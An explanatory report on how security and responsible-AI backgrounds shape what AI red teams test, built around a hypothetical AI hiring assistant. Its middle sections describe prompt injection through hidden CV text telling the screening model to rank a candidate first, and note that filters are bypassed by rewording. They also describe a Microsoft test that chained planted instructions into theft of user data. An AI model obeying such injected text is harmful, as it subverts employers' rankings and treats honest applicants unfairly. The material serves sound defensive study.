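# How security and responsible-AI professional cultures shape what AI red teams look for

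## What is an AI red team, and who works on one?

An AI red team is a group that probes an AI system for failures so that its makers can fix them, or at least weigh them, before they cause harm. Much of the work is trial and error. A tester writes a request, reads the output, changes the wording and tries again. Some testers also attack the software and data around the model. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the companies that have adopted such teams.

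Many red-teamers come from one of two professions, security or responsible AI (RAI). Security people work out how an intruder could get into a computer system and how to prevent it. RAI is a company function and research tradition that deals with fairness, harmful content and effects on people. The history of the term "red team" partly explains how both groups came to share a job title.

### From war games to computer networks

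Accounts of the name's origin differ. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military and say red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in the Cold War. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates formal American use to as early as the 1960s. Whatever the name's origin, commanders assign some of their own people to play the enemy and see how the plan holds up. The enemy, or adversary, is someone who wants the system to fail and tries to make that happen.

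Military red teaming later broadened. Majumdar and colleagues recount that after the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failures in Iraq, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge assumptions and argue against the prevailing view. A former member of US Central Command's red team writes in War on the Rocks that the job in 2012 and 2013 was to expose flawed logic before it became part of war plans, and that it was "never just 'thinking like the enemy.'"

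*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the inherited methods into three families. Alternative analysis means building the best case for a different reading of the facts. Simulations act out an attack or a breakdown. Vulnerability probes collect evidence of how a system fails under rare or hostile conditions. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes an attack or failure possible. Some of these methods need no enemy. In a pre-mortem, for instance, planners assume that their plan has already failed and look for the causes. People who argue about what "real" red teaming is tend to consider only one of these families.

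The US National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to test classified systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. Some of the recruits were hackers. Singh and colleagues describe how people whom governments and the press had treated as criminals in the 1980s became consultants and employees. In 1998 L0pht, a group of hackers, told a US Senate hearing, at the senators' invitation, why computer security had to improve. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST now defines a red team as an authorised group that emulates "a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" to help the defenders, known as the blue team.

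This step kept the adversary, the permission to attack and the defenders who learn from the attack. It dropped much of the argument over whether the plan itself was wise, because red teams were now testing an organisation's defences. Experienced practitioners would dispute how much was lost. They say that a penetration test looks for exploitable weaknesses in a particular target, while a red team also examines people and procedures. One of them told Singh and colleagues that the job had been to tell the client it needed a risk assessment, not to attack models.

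The idea of a threat model also comes from security work. A threat model is a written statement of who might cause harm, how, through which weakness and with what result. For a payroll database, one entry might be a former employee who logs in with a password that nobody cancelled and copies the salary records. A team working from this entry will check old accounts, but it has no reason to ask whether the payroll software underpays part-time staff.

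### One name for two jobs

The first proposals to red-team AI used "red team" in its security sense. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described a red team as security experts, members of the organisation, or both, who plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's systems and practices. Microsoft founded an AI red team that year and later also gave it responsible-AI work.

During 2022 the term "red teaming" also began to cover eliciting bad output from AI models, in steps that Singh and colleagues list. In February Google DeepMind used one language model to generate test cases that exposed bad behaviour in another. In April OpenAI reported that outside experts had searched its image generator DALL·E 2 for bias, harassment, disinformation and explicit content. In August Anthropic described a project with several hundred untrained crowdworkers, people who do small online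 tasks for pay. Gillespie and colleagues report that the workers were told to "make the AI behave badly" and then judged whether the answers were harmful. They didn't have to break into any system. ChatGPT appeared in November, and eliciting bad output soon became the most familiar form of AI red teaming.

The security term "red team" expanded easily to cover other kinds of AI testing, partly for a technical reason. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text. A security practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed called this the basic problem, because text from a user can pass for a command. Someone trying to steal data and someone trying to provoke a slur therefore type into the same text box, and their work looks alike from the outside.

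Social media companies had spent years removing what their users wrote, but with generative AI the company's own product writes the text. A responsible-AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the public may take this text for the company's own voice, so it needs to meet a higher standard. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the resulting lists of concerns closely match those of content moderation: hate speech, graphic violence, self-harm, and child abuse. Developers also had few alternatives to red teaming. One practitioner said it made up for the lack of good evaluations of generative models.

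When red teaming moved into AI, it lost parts of both traditions it came from. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2023 that by focusing on prompts, the requests that users type, AI red teaming had abandoned part of what the term meant in cybersecurity. CSET wrote that coaxing a chatbot past its restrictions resembles stress testing and leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or poisoning the data it learns from. Majumdar and colleagues regret that companies test a model they have already built, so nobody on the red team gets to ask whether the project was a good idea or how the model will behave among real users and other software.

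The new usage added the benign user, a person who meets a failure without trying to cause one. Singh and colleagues give an example from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which participants looked for harmless-seeming prompts that produced unsafe images. Prompts containing the words "full body", "beach" and "ocean", which someone planning a holiday poster could have typed, produced nudity. Security methods, however, are poorly suited to such users. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," said a responsible-AI practitioner who had joined this work. Another disliked the term because it implied that the company's customers were the adversary.

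One security professional told Singh and colleagues that the security community gets "really salty" when colleagues call fairness or transparency testing red teaming, and says "that's not really red-teaming". Another thought much of the new work was ordinary checking that should have happened before release.

Government texts then made the broad meaning official. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its first example of a flaw was "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The definition described adversarial methods as what red teams most often use, not as a requirement, so a test without an adversary could still qualify.

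Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected soon afterwards that this was an umbrella term. It arguably covered penetration tests, automated scans and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), which have different methods and purposes. They also noted that US law gives some protection to researchers who probe software for security flaws in good faith, but it was unclear whether someone who probes a chatbot for bias would be protected too.

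Executive Order 14148 revoked the earlier order on 20 January 2025, after fifteen months, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Its wording is still in use, and NIST's glossary repeats its main clause in the entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *AI Red Teaming*, defines the practice as third-party "safety and security evaluation", and a Department of Defense lexicon calls it an "evolving term" for any of a number of testing exercises. The laboratories were already using the word loosely in 2022, so the order probably spread and legitimised the habit more than it created it.

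### Who does the work

People enter security by different routes, and many teach themselves. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) surveyed 29 practitioners and found that 93% had learned through self-study and 55% through formal education. The sample is small, and part of the questionnaire concerned puzzles from a hacking competition, which may have attracted the self-taught. Still, the result fits the profession's history. These competitions, called capture-the-flag contests, reward whoever first exploits a weakness and shows the hidden "flag" as proof.

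Security people work for government agencies, consultancies, specialist firms and the security departments of large companies. They meet at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference that held a public contest on chatbots in 2023, and at academic venues such as USENIX Security. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes the people who traditionally did red teaming as "security engineers inside a company".

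Responsible AI has no comparable standard route into the profession. The organisers of the workshop that Zhang and colleagues proposed are a fairly representative mix: students of human-computer interaction, sociologists, an anthropologist, and a former documentary filmmaker with a degree in communication. The field's conferences include CHI (human-computer interaction), CSCW (cooperative work and social computing) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency). Many people in the field hold university posts. Gillespie and colleagues find red-teamers at companies in responsible-AI groups, legal and compliance departments, and trust and safety divisions, which deal with abuse and enforce content rules.

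These are tendencies, and many people work across both professions. One of the workshop's organisers publishes at both CHI and USENIX Security, and another founded Microsoft's AI red team. Volunteers, crowdworkers and specialists in subjects such as medicine or chemistry also take part. But companies still recruit from familiar fields. OpenAI enlisted more than 50 outside experts to test its model GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and most came from trust and safety or cybersecurity, according to Gillespie and colleagues.

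People with different backgrounds also describe the job differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms spoke of simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while another interviewee compared the work to online content moderation. Because the testers at outsourcing firms also had different clients and contracts, it is unclear from the interviews whether profession explains the difference.

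The word "safety" also has several definitions. CSET distinguishes AI safety, which it defines as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, from AI security, the defence of systems against malicious actors. Singh and colleagues use "safety" for the prevention of all harms from AI, including security and fairness. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes it as "encoding alignment with human values" and sees federal policy moving away from safety in that sense and towards security, most recently with an executive order of June 2026. A security engineer who calls a model safe may therefore mean that no outsider can take control of it, while a responsible-AI colleague may understand that it will not demean or mislead its users.

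To avoid this, this report uses "security" to mean defence against an adversary, and "responsible AI" to mean work on fairness, harmful content and effects on people. It uses "safety" only when a person or institution it discusses does, and with their meaning. "AI red team" has the wide sense given at the start, which covers both kinds of work, whether or not an adversary is involved.

### An example and a question

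Suppose a large employer uses an AI assistant to rank job applications. The assistant compares each CV and cover letter with the job description and the company's files on earlier applicants, then gives recruiters a score and short summary for each applicant, along with a ranked list. Recruiters interview people near the top of the list, and applicants never see their scores.

If the employer asks a red team to examine this assistant before it goes into use, there is some reason to expect that the team's professional make-up will affect what it counts as a threat. Gillespie and colleagues recall that social media companies first relied on their own engineers and other employees to spot harmful content, and often underestimated the harms faced by women and by marginalised racial, ethnic and sexual groups. That precedent shows that the choice of judges matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect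 of profession, because the engineers also differed from the people harmed in other ways.

According to a CSET account of a December 2024 workshop, a company first predicts what effects its model will have, and this prediction shapes the choice of testers, the scenarios they receive and the decisions that follow. A company worried about intruders, for example, will hire security engineers to look for them, and the resulting report will focus on intruders. This creates a further difficulty, because nobody could tell from the report alone whether the engineers' training or the company's earlier decisions had narrowed the search.

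## What do security professionals look for?

A security engineer who examines the hiring assistant will probably begin by asking who would want to attack it. That person is the actor in the threat model. The engineer then adds the asset (an honest ranking and the files on earlier applicants), the actor's means (skills, money and access), the weakness and the impact. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming, recommends writing a threat model for particular kinds of attacker, with their goals, resources and usual methods. An applicant with no technical skill and a thief who wants to sell home addresses lead to quite different tests.

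Nobody can test every entry on such a list, so security professionals rank them. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, "If you defend everything, you're defending nothing." He wants each organisation to rank three threats in a "hierarchy of harm": losing the use of its systems, losing control of its data, and plain theft. The ranking also depends on how hard an attack is. A flaw that lets anyone with a browser read applicants' files ranks above one that takes a bribed employee and six months of work to exploit, even if the damage would be the same.

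### Catalogues of attacks and scores for flaws

Security teams can base their tests on ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real intruders have used, published by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. In ATT&CK, a tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage of a break-in, such as getting in or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of doing it. The October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks and covers 182 groups of attackers, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A red team can choose a group that has attacked similar companies, look up its techniques and imitate them. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as a "common language", and two firms that have never worked together can use it to compare their defences technique by technique.

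ATLAS, which MITRE began in 2020, does the same for attacks on AI. MITRE (2023) draws the entries from real attacks and from demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. The July 2026 edition of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics, and every description opens with the words "The adversary is". Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Five banks, four security firms and Microsoft were among the contributors. The people who extend the catalogue therefore mostly defend large organisations, which probably influences the attacks they propose.

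Security teams commonly grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, an analyst has to determine whether the attacker needs an account with special rights and whether a user has to do something first. The analyst also rates how badly an attack would damage confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the data) and availability (the system works when people need it), both for the flawed system and for others that it could affect. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the answers produce a score from 0 to 10.

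The basic CVSS score reflects a flaw's "worst-case severity", as FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* puts it. Organisations can then adjust the score for attacks that are actually happening and for their own set-up. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the unadjusted score measures severity, not risk, but bounty payments are often tied to it anyway. Barlow's *Beyond CVSS* (2026), on the website of the bounty firm Intigriti, explains that bug bounty programmes pay different rates for "critical" and "high" findings. Anyone who hopes to live off bounties therefore has good reason to look for flaws that score well.

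### What makes a good finding

Security professionals have firm expectations of a finding, which is a failure that a red team accepts as worth reporting. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write that traditional vulnerabilities are usually "reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". In one such case at Microsoft, a video-processing application contained an old version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and an attacker could reach resources inside the system by uploading a specially made file. Anyone with the file could repeat the attack, and the cause was a known type of flaw in a single component. Developers installed a secure version and cut the component off from the network.

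That case also had a repair, which security people tend to expect. Sinha and colleagues observe that small code changes often fix ordinary software flaws, but many of the best-known flaws in AI have no known fix. More than a decade of research has not produced one for adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier misreads them. Security professionals have faced this before with Spectre, a family of processor flaws that has no general patch, so the industry blocks known exploits and adds other layers of protection. A flaw without a repair can still be a good finding, but the report has to recommend something other than a patch.

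Language models also make attacks harder to repeat. The same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth, so the tester has to report how many attempts it took as well as the successful transcript.

### A hidden line in a CV

Suppose an applicant adds a line to a CV in white letters on a white background, telling the employer's AI assistant to rank this candidate first. Recruiters don't see the line, but the software that extracts the text passes it to the model, which may treat it as an instruction from the employer. Security professionals call this prompt injection. MITRE's ATLAS covers this way of hiding text in its entry *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*.

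*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) sets out a threat model in which the employer is trusted and the applicant is not. The attack requires only that some of the applicant's text reach the part of the prompt reserved for the employer's instructions. White letters, tiny fonts and file metadata are just ways of getting it there unseen.

Barach then tested defences on 104 synthetic documents. Without any defence, every CV with an injected command changed the outcome. Filters that removed hidden text and suspicious phrases still left 16.7% of the attacks working, since an attacker who knows the filter can reword the command. When Barach also put the CV in a separate block marked as data, no attack worked. But Barach's simulated screener checked for commands only outside the block, so this result follows from the design, and a real language model might still obey text inside the block.

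Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two real models rank pools of ten CVs after adding a single sentence to one CV. When all ten candidates had equal experience, a sentence ordering the model to classify the candidate as superior raised the CV by about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and a little over two with GPT-4o-mini. Simple praise worked just as well on DeepSeek but moved the CV by less than one place on GPT-4o-mini. In pools where half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, the order raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places on average with DeepSeek. The study covered one job and used CVs that shared a template, so the effects may differ in size at a real employer.

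Some job applicants hide text in their CVs to influence AI screening. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text that seemed meant to influence the screening. They did not test whether it worked. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Its rate may be higher because it attracts different applicants or counts more things as hidden text.

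In over 90% of the hireEZ cases, the hidden text contained no command. It was mostly lists of skills, which some applicants were already hiding in their CVs in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested two general-purpose detectors built to spot explicit commands, which is how security researchers understood the attack. On a test set of 10,000 CVs, the detectors caught only 5% and 7% of the doctored ones.

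### Why one working path is enough

The employer has to stop every kind of hidden text, while the applicant needs only one kind that works. This is why security people care less about how the assistant treats an average CV than about the worst that a determined person could make it do. A low success rate is less comforting than it sounds. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. A single attempt then fails with probability 0.99, and 300 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99^300, which is about 0.05. The chance of at least one success is

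1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system resists 99% of attempts, and a persistent attacker would still very probably get through.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If 300 applicants copy the same hidden line from an online template, it may work for nearly all of them or for nearly none. Some attempts are also easier to repeat than others. Someone with a script can send 300 prompts to a public chatbot in minutes, but an applicant who sends 300 CVs to one employer will attract attention. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the tester wanted, is therefore a poor measure of risk unless the team also knows how easily an attacker can repeat the attempt without being noticed.

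Worst-case reasoning about a lone attacker can also miss what happens when many people attack at once. In their experiments, Baxi and colleagues found that the advantage from injecting text shrank as more applicants did it, and had almost disappeared once about 80% did. They conclude that tests of isolated attacks can seriously misjudge how vulnerable a ranking system is.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can prove. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked by hand 100 CVs that both of their detectors had passed, and found no hidden text. But if 3% of the CVs the detectors passed did contain hidden text, a sample of 100 would still show none about one time in twenty. The detectors passed more than 61,000 CVs in that comparison, so 3% would be over 1,800, about twice as many as they flagged. The researchers sensibly call their 1% figure a lower bound.

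Training and pay both encourage this way of thinking. Capture-the-flag contests and bug bounties reward the one attempt that works. It is hard to say whether training or pay has more influence.

### Permission, disclosure and the whole system

Before a test, the red team and the organisation that invited it agree on rules of engagement. According to Sinha and colleagues, these cover the scope of the test, the attackers to imitate, what testers must not do, their legal protection, and the timetable for reporting and publishing. The rules exist to prevent accidents and lawsuits, but they also favour some risks, methods and skills over others, which affects what the team finds.

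Testers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and only then publish. The red team has to demonstrate the flaw and argue that it is serious, and the maker has to work on it. Sinha and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same weakness, and better coordination might have prevented that.

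Security professionals also insist on testing the whole system, because an attacker will take the easiest way in whether or not it involves AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation in which testers first used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Someone who tested only the model's answers might have noticed a few odd replies but missed the data theft.

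Many published AI tests are narrower than this. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported the preliminary scanning that a cyber team would do. Papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do at work, since companies keep many results private, but the two sets of papers clearly covered different parts of the same systems.

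Few security professionals expect to make a system completely secure. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim as making a successful attack harder, ideally until the effort and risk far outweigh what the attacker would gain. If hiding text in a CV takes days of experiments and carries a real risk of rejection, most applicants won't bother. Martin similarly thinks the basic measures that security standards recommend would reduce harm "quite substantially" without eliminating it. A security team can therefore approve a system it knows can be broken. However, these practitioners are describing how the work should be done, and Sinha and colleagues themselves complain that researchers who attack AI systems often skip disclosure or ignore realistic threats.

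### Harm without an attacker

Now suppose the assistant gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment because few of the company's past hires had any. Nobody has attacked anything, so the entry for the actor stays blank. No secrets have leaked, nobody has tampered with the data and the system is running normally, so CVSS has nothing to measure. Barach explicitly puts "unfair scoring by the operator" out of scope, as a fairness matter for other tools, which is almost unavoidable in a threat model that treats the employer as trusted. Barlow sees the same difficulty for bounty programmes, because an AI agent can produce harmful output "while remaining technically secure".

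Security professionals also usually see an organisation as the victim. Sinha and colleagues write that traditional cyber red teaming deals mainly with harms to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, and all three of Martin's threats affect organisations. Even in the hidden-text attack, the obvious victim for a security engineer is the employer, whose ranking of applicants is wrong. The threat model may leave out an honest applicant who drops from third place to fourth and so misses an interview.

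Security professionals can answer that nothing in their method excludes accidents or third parties. The *External Harms* entry in MITRE's ATLAS covers damage to users and the general public. C2PA, a coalition whose technical standard records where images and videos come from, assessed the harms its standard might cause and asked who would be affected, "including non-users". Microsoft's threat model allows the actor to be an ordinary user. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* lists three mechanisms for intentional harm and three for unintentional harm. Barach also considers bystanders, noting that a false alarm about a real candidate "is itself a harm", and designed the risk score so that weak signals alone, however many, could not push a CV to the top of the scale.

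The hidden-text case also supports this answer, because some of the supposed attackers may be innocent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues define the attacker as a malicious job applicant. But one of them, Tianlong Chen, says in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) that the team does not attribute malicious intent to applicants, since some may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. An engineer who wants to treat these applicants fairly already has to think about benign users.

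So the method can cover the applicant with the employment gap, but the standard tools give little help in finding that person. The ATLAS entry on external harms still begins with adversaries who abuse their access. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, the current version of CVSS, includes a measure of safety but does not count it in the score. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, a project to adapt such scores to AI, calls CVSS insufficient for the purpose, yet it lists adversarial attacks as the first challenge. A security engineer who wants to include the applicant has to think of that person unprompted, then argue for the finding's priority without a score to support it.

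## What do responsible-AI practitioners look for?

A responsible-AI practitioner would probably start with the applicant who has a gap in employment, whom the security tools have trouble finding. The practitioner wants to know who is harmed, how often compared with other people, and how those people have been treated in the past. Low scores for applicants with gaps are more serious if most of them are women who left work to care for children than if they are people who took a year off to travel. Employers have long passed over such women, and an assistant that compares applicants with the company's past hires may continue the practice.

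This harm can occur without anyone attacking the assistant and without any single score being wrong. Marking down a long employment gap may be defensible in each case, especially in a job where skills date quickly, and a recruiter who reads one summary at a time will notice nothing odd. The harm becomes visible only when someone collects the scores and compares groups, which applicants can't do because they never see their scores.

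A simpler example comes from machine translation between English and languages that use one pronoun for both "he" and "she". Software that translated "she is a doctor" and "he is a nurse" into such a language and back produced "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". Each result is an acceptable translation of the gender-neutral sentence, but together they reflect a gender stereotype.

### Lost opportunities and demeaning pictures

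These examples show two kinds of harm, which the field calls allocative and representational. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits the distinction to a 2017 paper by Barocas and colleagues. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or medical care, from certain people or groups. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaves it out altogether.

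Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, explained both terms at a large machine-learning conference in December 2017. In the talk, which Gizmodo reported, Crawford said an allocative harm occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". According to Packt Hub's summary, Crawford described allocation as immediate and easy to count because it happens at the moment of a decision. Representational harm affects attitudes and beliefs slowly, so it is harder to define formally or to track. Crawford also thought representational harm underlay allocative harm.

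The hiring assistant could cause allocative harm by leaving qualified women off the shortlist. It could also cause representational harm by calling men "decisive" and equally senior women "supportive" in its summaries, even when the scores are identical. Recruiters who read hundreds of these summaries may then invite fewer women to interview, which is an allocative harm.

A single case can be enough to establish a representational harm. In 2015 a user of Google Photos found that the app had labelled pictures of Black friends as gorillas. Racists have used that comparison for centuries, so people could recognise the harm without knowing the app's error rate for other groups. Mistaking a white person for a seal would have been an equally bad recognition error but much less harmful.

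### Counting the shortlist

Allocative harm usually takes more evidence. Suppose the employer tries out the assistant on 1,000 applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. It shortlists 150 people from A and 105 from B, which is 30% and 21%. The ratio of the two rates is

0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal law on job discrimination, sets out a rule of thumb for such ratios in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024). Under this "four-fifths rule", federal agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. They generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact. The assistant's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. To reach 0.80, it would have had to shortlist 120 people from group B, 15 more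 than it did.

The gap might still be luck, since another batch of applicants would have given slightly different rates. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary from batch to batch by chance. For two independent groups of 500 it is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 500) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. The gap of 9 points is more than three times as large. If the assistant really shortlisted both groups at the same rate, a gap of this size in either direction would turn up about once in a thousand batches.

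If the employer tested only 50 applicants per group and found about the same rates, the standard error would rise to about 8.7 points, nearly as much as the gap itself. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in ten. The ratio would still be 0.70, so anyone who looked only at the ratio would reach the same conclusion on much weaker evidence. The guidelines make an exception when the numbers are too small to be reliable, and allow agencies to consider results from a longer period.

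With very large numbers, the rule can make the opposite error and miss a real disparity. If the assistant shortlisted 30% of 50,000 applicants from A and 27% of 50,000 from B, the ratio would be 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the standard error would be only about 0.3 points, so the 3-point gap would be far too large to be chance, and 1,500 fewer applicants from B would be shortlisted than at A's rate. Under the guidelines, a difference that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

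A single transcript therefore cannot establish a disparity. A tester might find a summary that describes a mother's career break as "a lack of commitment". That is offensive and a good reason to look further, but the assistant may write the same about fathers, or may have written it only once in a thousand CVs. Although a security engineer can prove a vulnerability with one hidden line of text that works, a responsible-AI practitioner needs hundreds of ordinary outputs and a comparison group to show a disparity. Microsoft's red team took this approach when it tested an image generator for gender bias.

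### Where the 80% came from

Responsible-AI practitioners have sometimes read too much into the four-fifths rule. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces it to guidance that California issued in 1972. By one account, the 80% threshold was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%. The drafters would have preferred a statistical test, but the officials who had to enforce the guidance couldn't be expected to run one. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to help pick out serious cases from a very large number of complaints.

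"Disparate impact" is the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without good reason. To establish it, lawyers have to choose a suitable comparison population, show that the practice caused the difference and answer the employer's defence that the business needs the practice. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. Watkins and Chen complain that popular fairness software reduces all this to one ratio and labels the result "disparate impact". The software therefore leaves out the legal context, even though the field asks others to pay attention to context.

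So the assistant may not be the cause of even the clear gap in the larger test. Group B may, for example, have contained fewer people with a licence that the job requires. To find out whether the assistant causes the gap, the team could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the suspected feature. It could also check whether high scores predict good work. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under civil rights law there is one question for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

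Besides setting the well-known ratio, the EEOC warns in its guidelines that evidence strong enough to justify a pass-or-fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people with the same test. The hiring assistant ranks people, so it may need stronger evidence than a screen would. Under the guidelines, an employer choosing between two methods that are about equally valid should use the one with less adverse impact. Agencies usually look first at the results of the whole hiring process, but they will examine a single step if it does much to continue a pattern that past discrimination created.

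The legal standing of these guidelines has weakened. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, might apply to AI hiring tools. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination". The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations.

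The EEOC also intends to withdraw them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review, and National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists planned dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Title VII remains in force, so rejected applicants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools. A red team can therefore still report the 0.70 ratio, but it has less official support in the United States for treating 0.80 as the threshold.

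### Lists, settings and the people affected

A team has to decide which harms to look for before it can compare groups. Responsible-AI practitioners often work from a risk taxonomy, a list of harm categories that they use much as security teams use ATT&CK. The list reminds testers of subjects they would otherwise forget, but it can also narrow their search. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of harm behind several collections of test prompts. AdvBench, with 500 adversarial strings, defines harm as a breach of the model's own safety constraints. HarmBench uses a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. A tester who works through either collection will judge replies one at a time, and would probably never notice a gap in shortlisting rates between groups.

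Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also interviewed 22 people who design, build or reuse such collections. They conclude that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the setting in which people use a model, the type of interaction and the particular user. They argue that this is partly due to ideas inherited from security. If a threat is always a malicious person, testers tend to miss harms such as stereotyping or the marginalisation of dialects. This is plausible, but convenience could have the same effect, since single prompts are quick to write and easy to score. The interviews also suggest that attention to context is partly an ideal of the responsible-AI field that professional testers don't always manage to follow.

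In the hiring case, what counts as a failure depends on context. A summary in a recruiter's file shouldn't mention a pregnancy, though the same detail is useful in a medical record. Dialect matters too. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models assigned speakers of African-American English to less prestigious jobs than speakers of Standard American English. A red team could adapt this by writing the same cover letter in both dialects and comparing the scores. Neither letter would look like an attack, and a tester who had never heard of dialect bias would have little reason to write a second version.

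For this reason practitioners try to consult the people whom a system affects. Parents returning to work could tell the team how they explain a gap on a CV, and disabled applicants might know which phrases have lost them interviews. *Organization Matters* cites work by Smith and colleagues, who designed fairness measures with people such as content providers on AI-driven platforms. The resulting measures were closer to what those people experienced as unfair. The paper also cites Deng and colleagues, who found that practitioners in companies struggled to apply general-purpose fairness toolkits to their own products, which is another reason to ask people who know the setting.

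Consulting users and affected communities often gives them little influence. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that the views of affected communities are often absent or tokenised. They draw on Delgado and colleagues, who found that organisations consult users and advocacy groups without giving them any power over decisions. Twitter tried to let more people set the agenda through its bias bounty, which paid outsiders to find harms in one of its tools.

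### Harms that people dispute

A security professional could accept the arithmetic and still object that these harms are too subjective to make good findings. People disagree about what is fair, the 80% threshold began as a compromise, and the US government now regards its own guidelines as unconstitutional. The findings are also hard to resolve permanently. Installing a newer version of one component fixed the flaw in Microsoft's video-processing application, but a gap between groups can reappear with the next model or the next batch of applicants.

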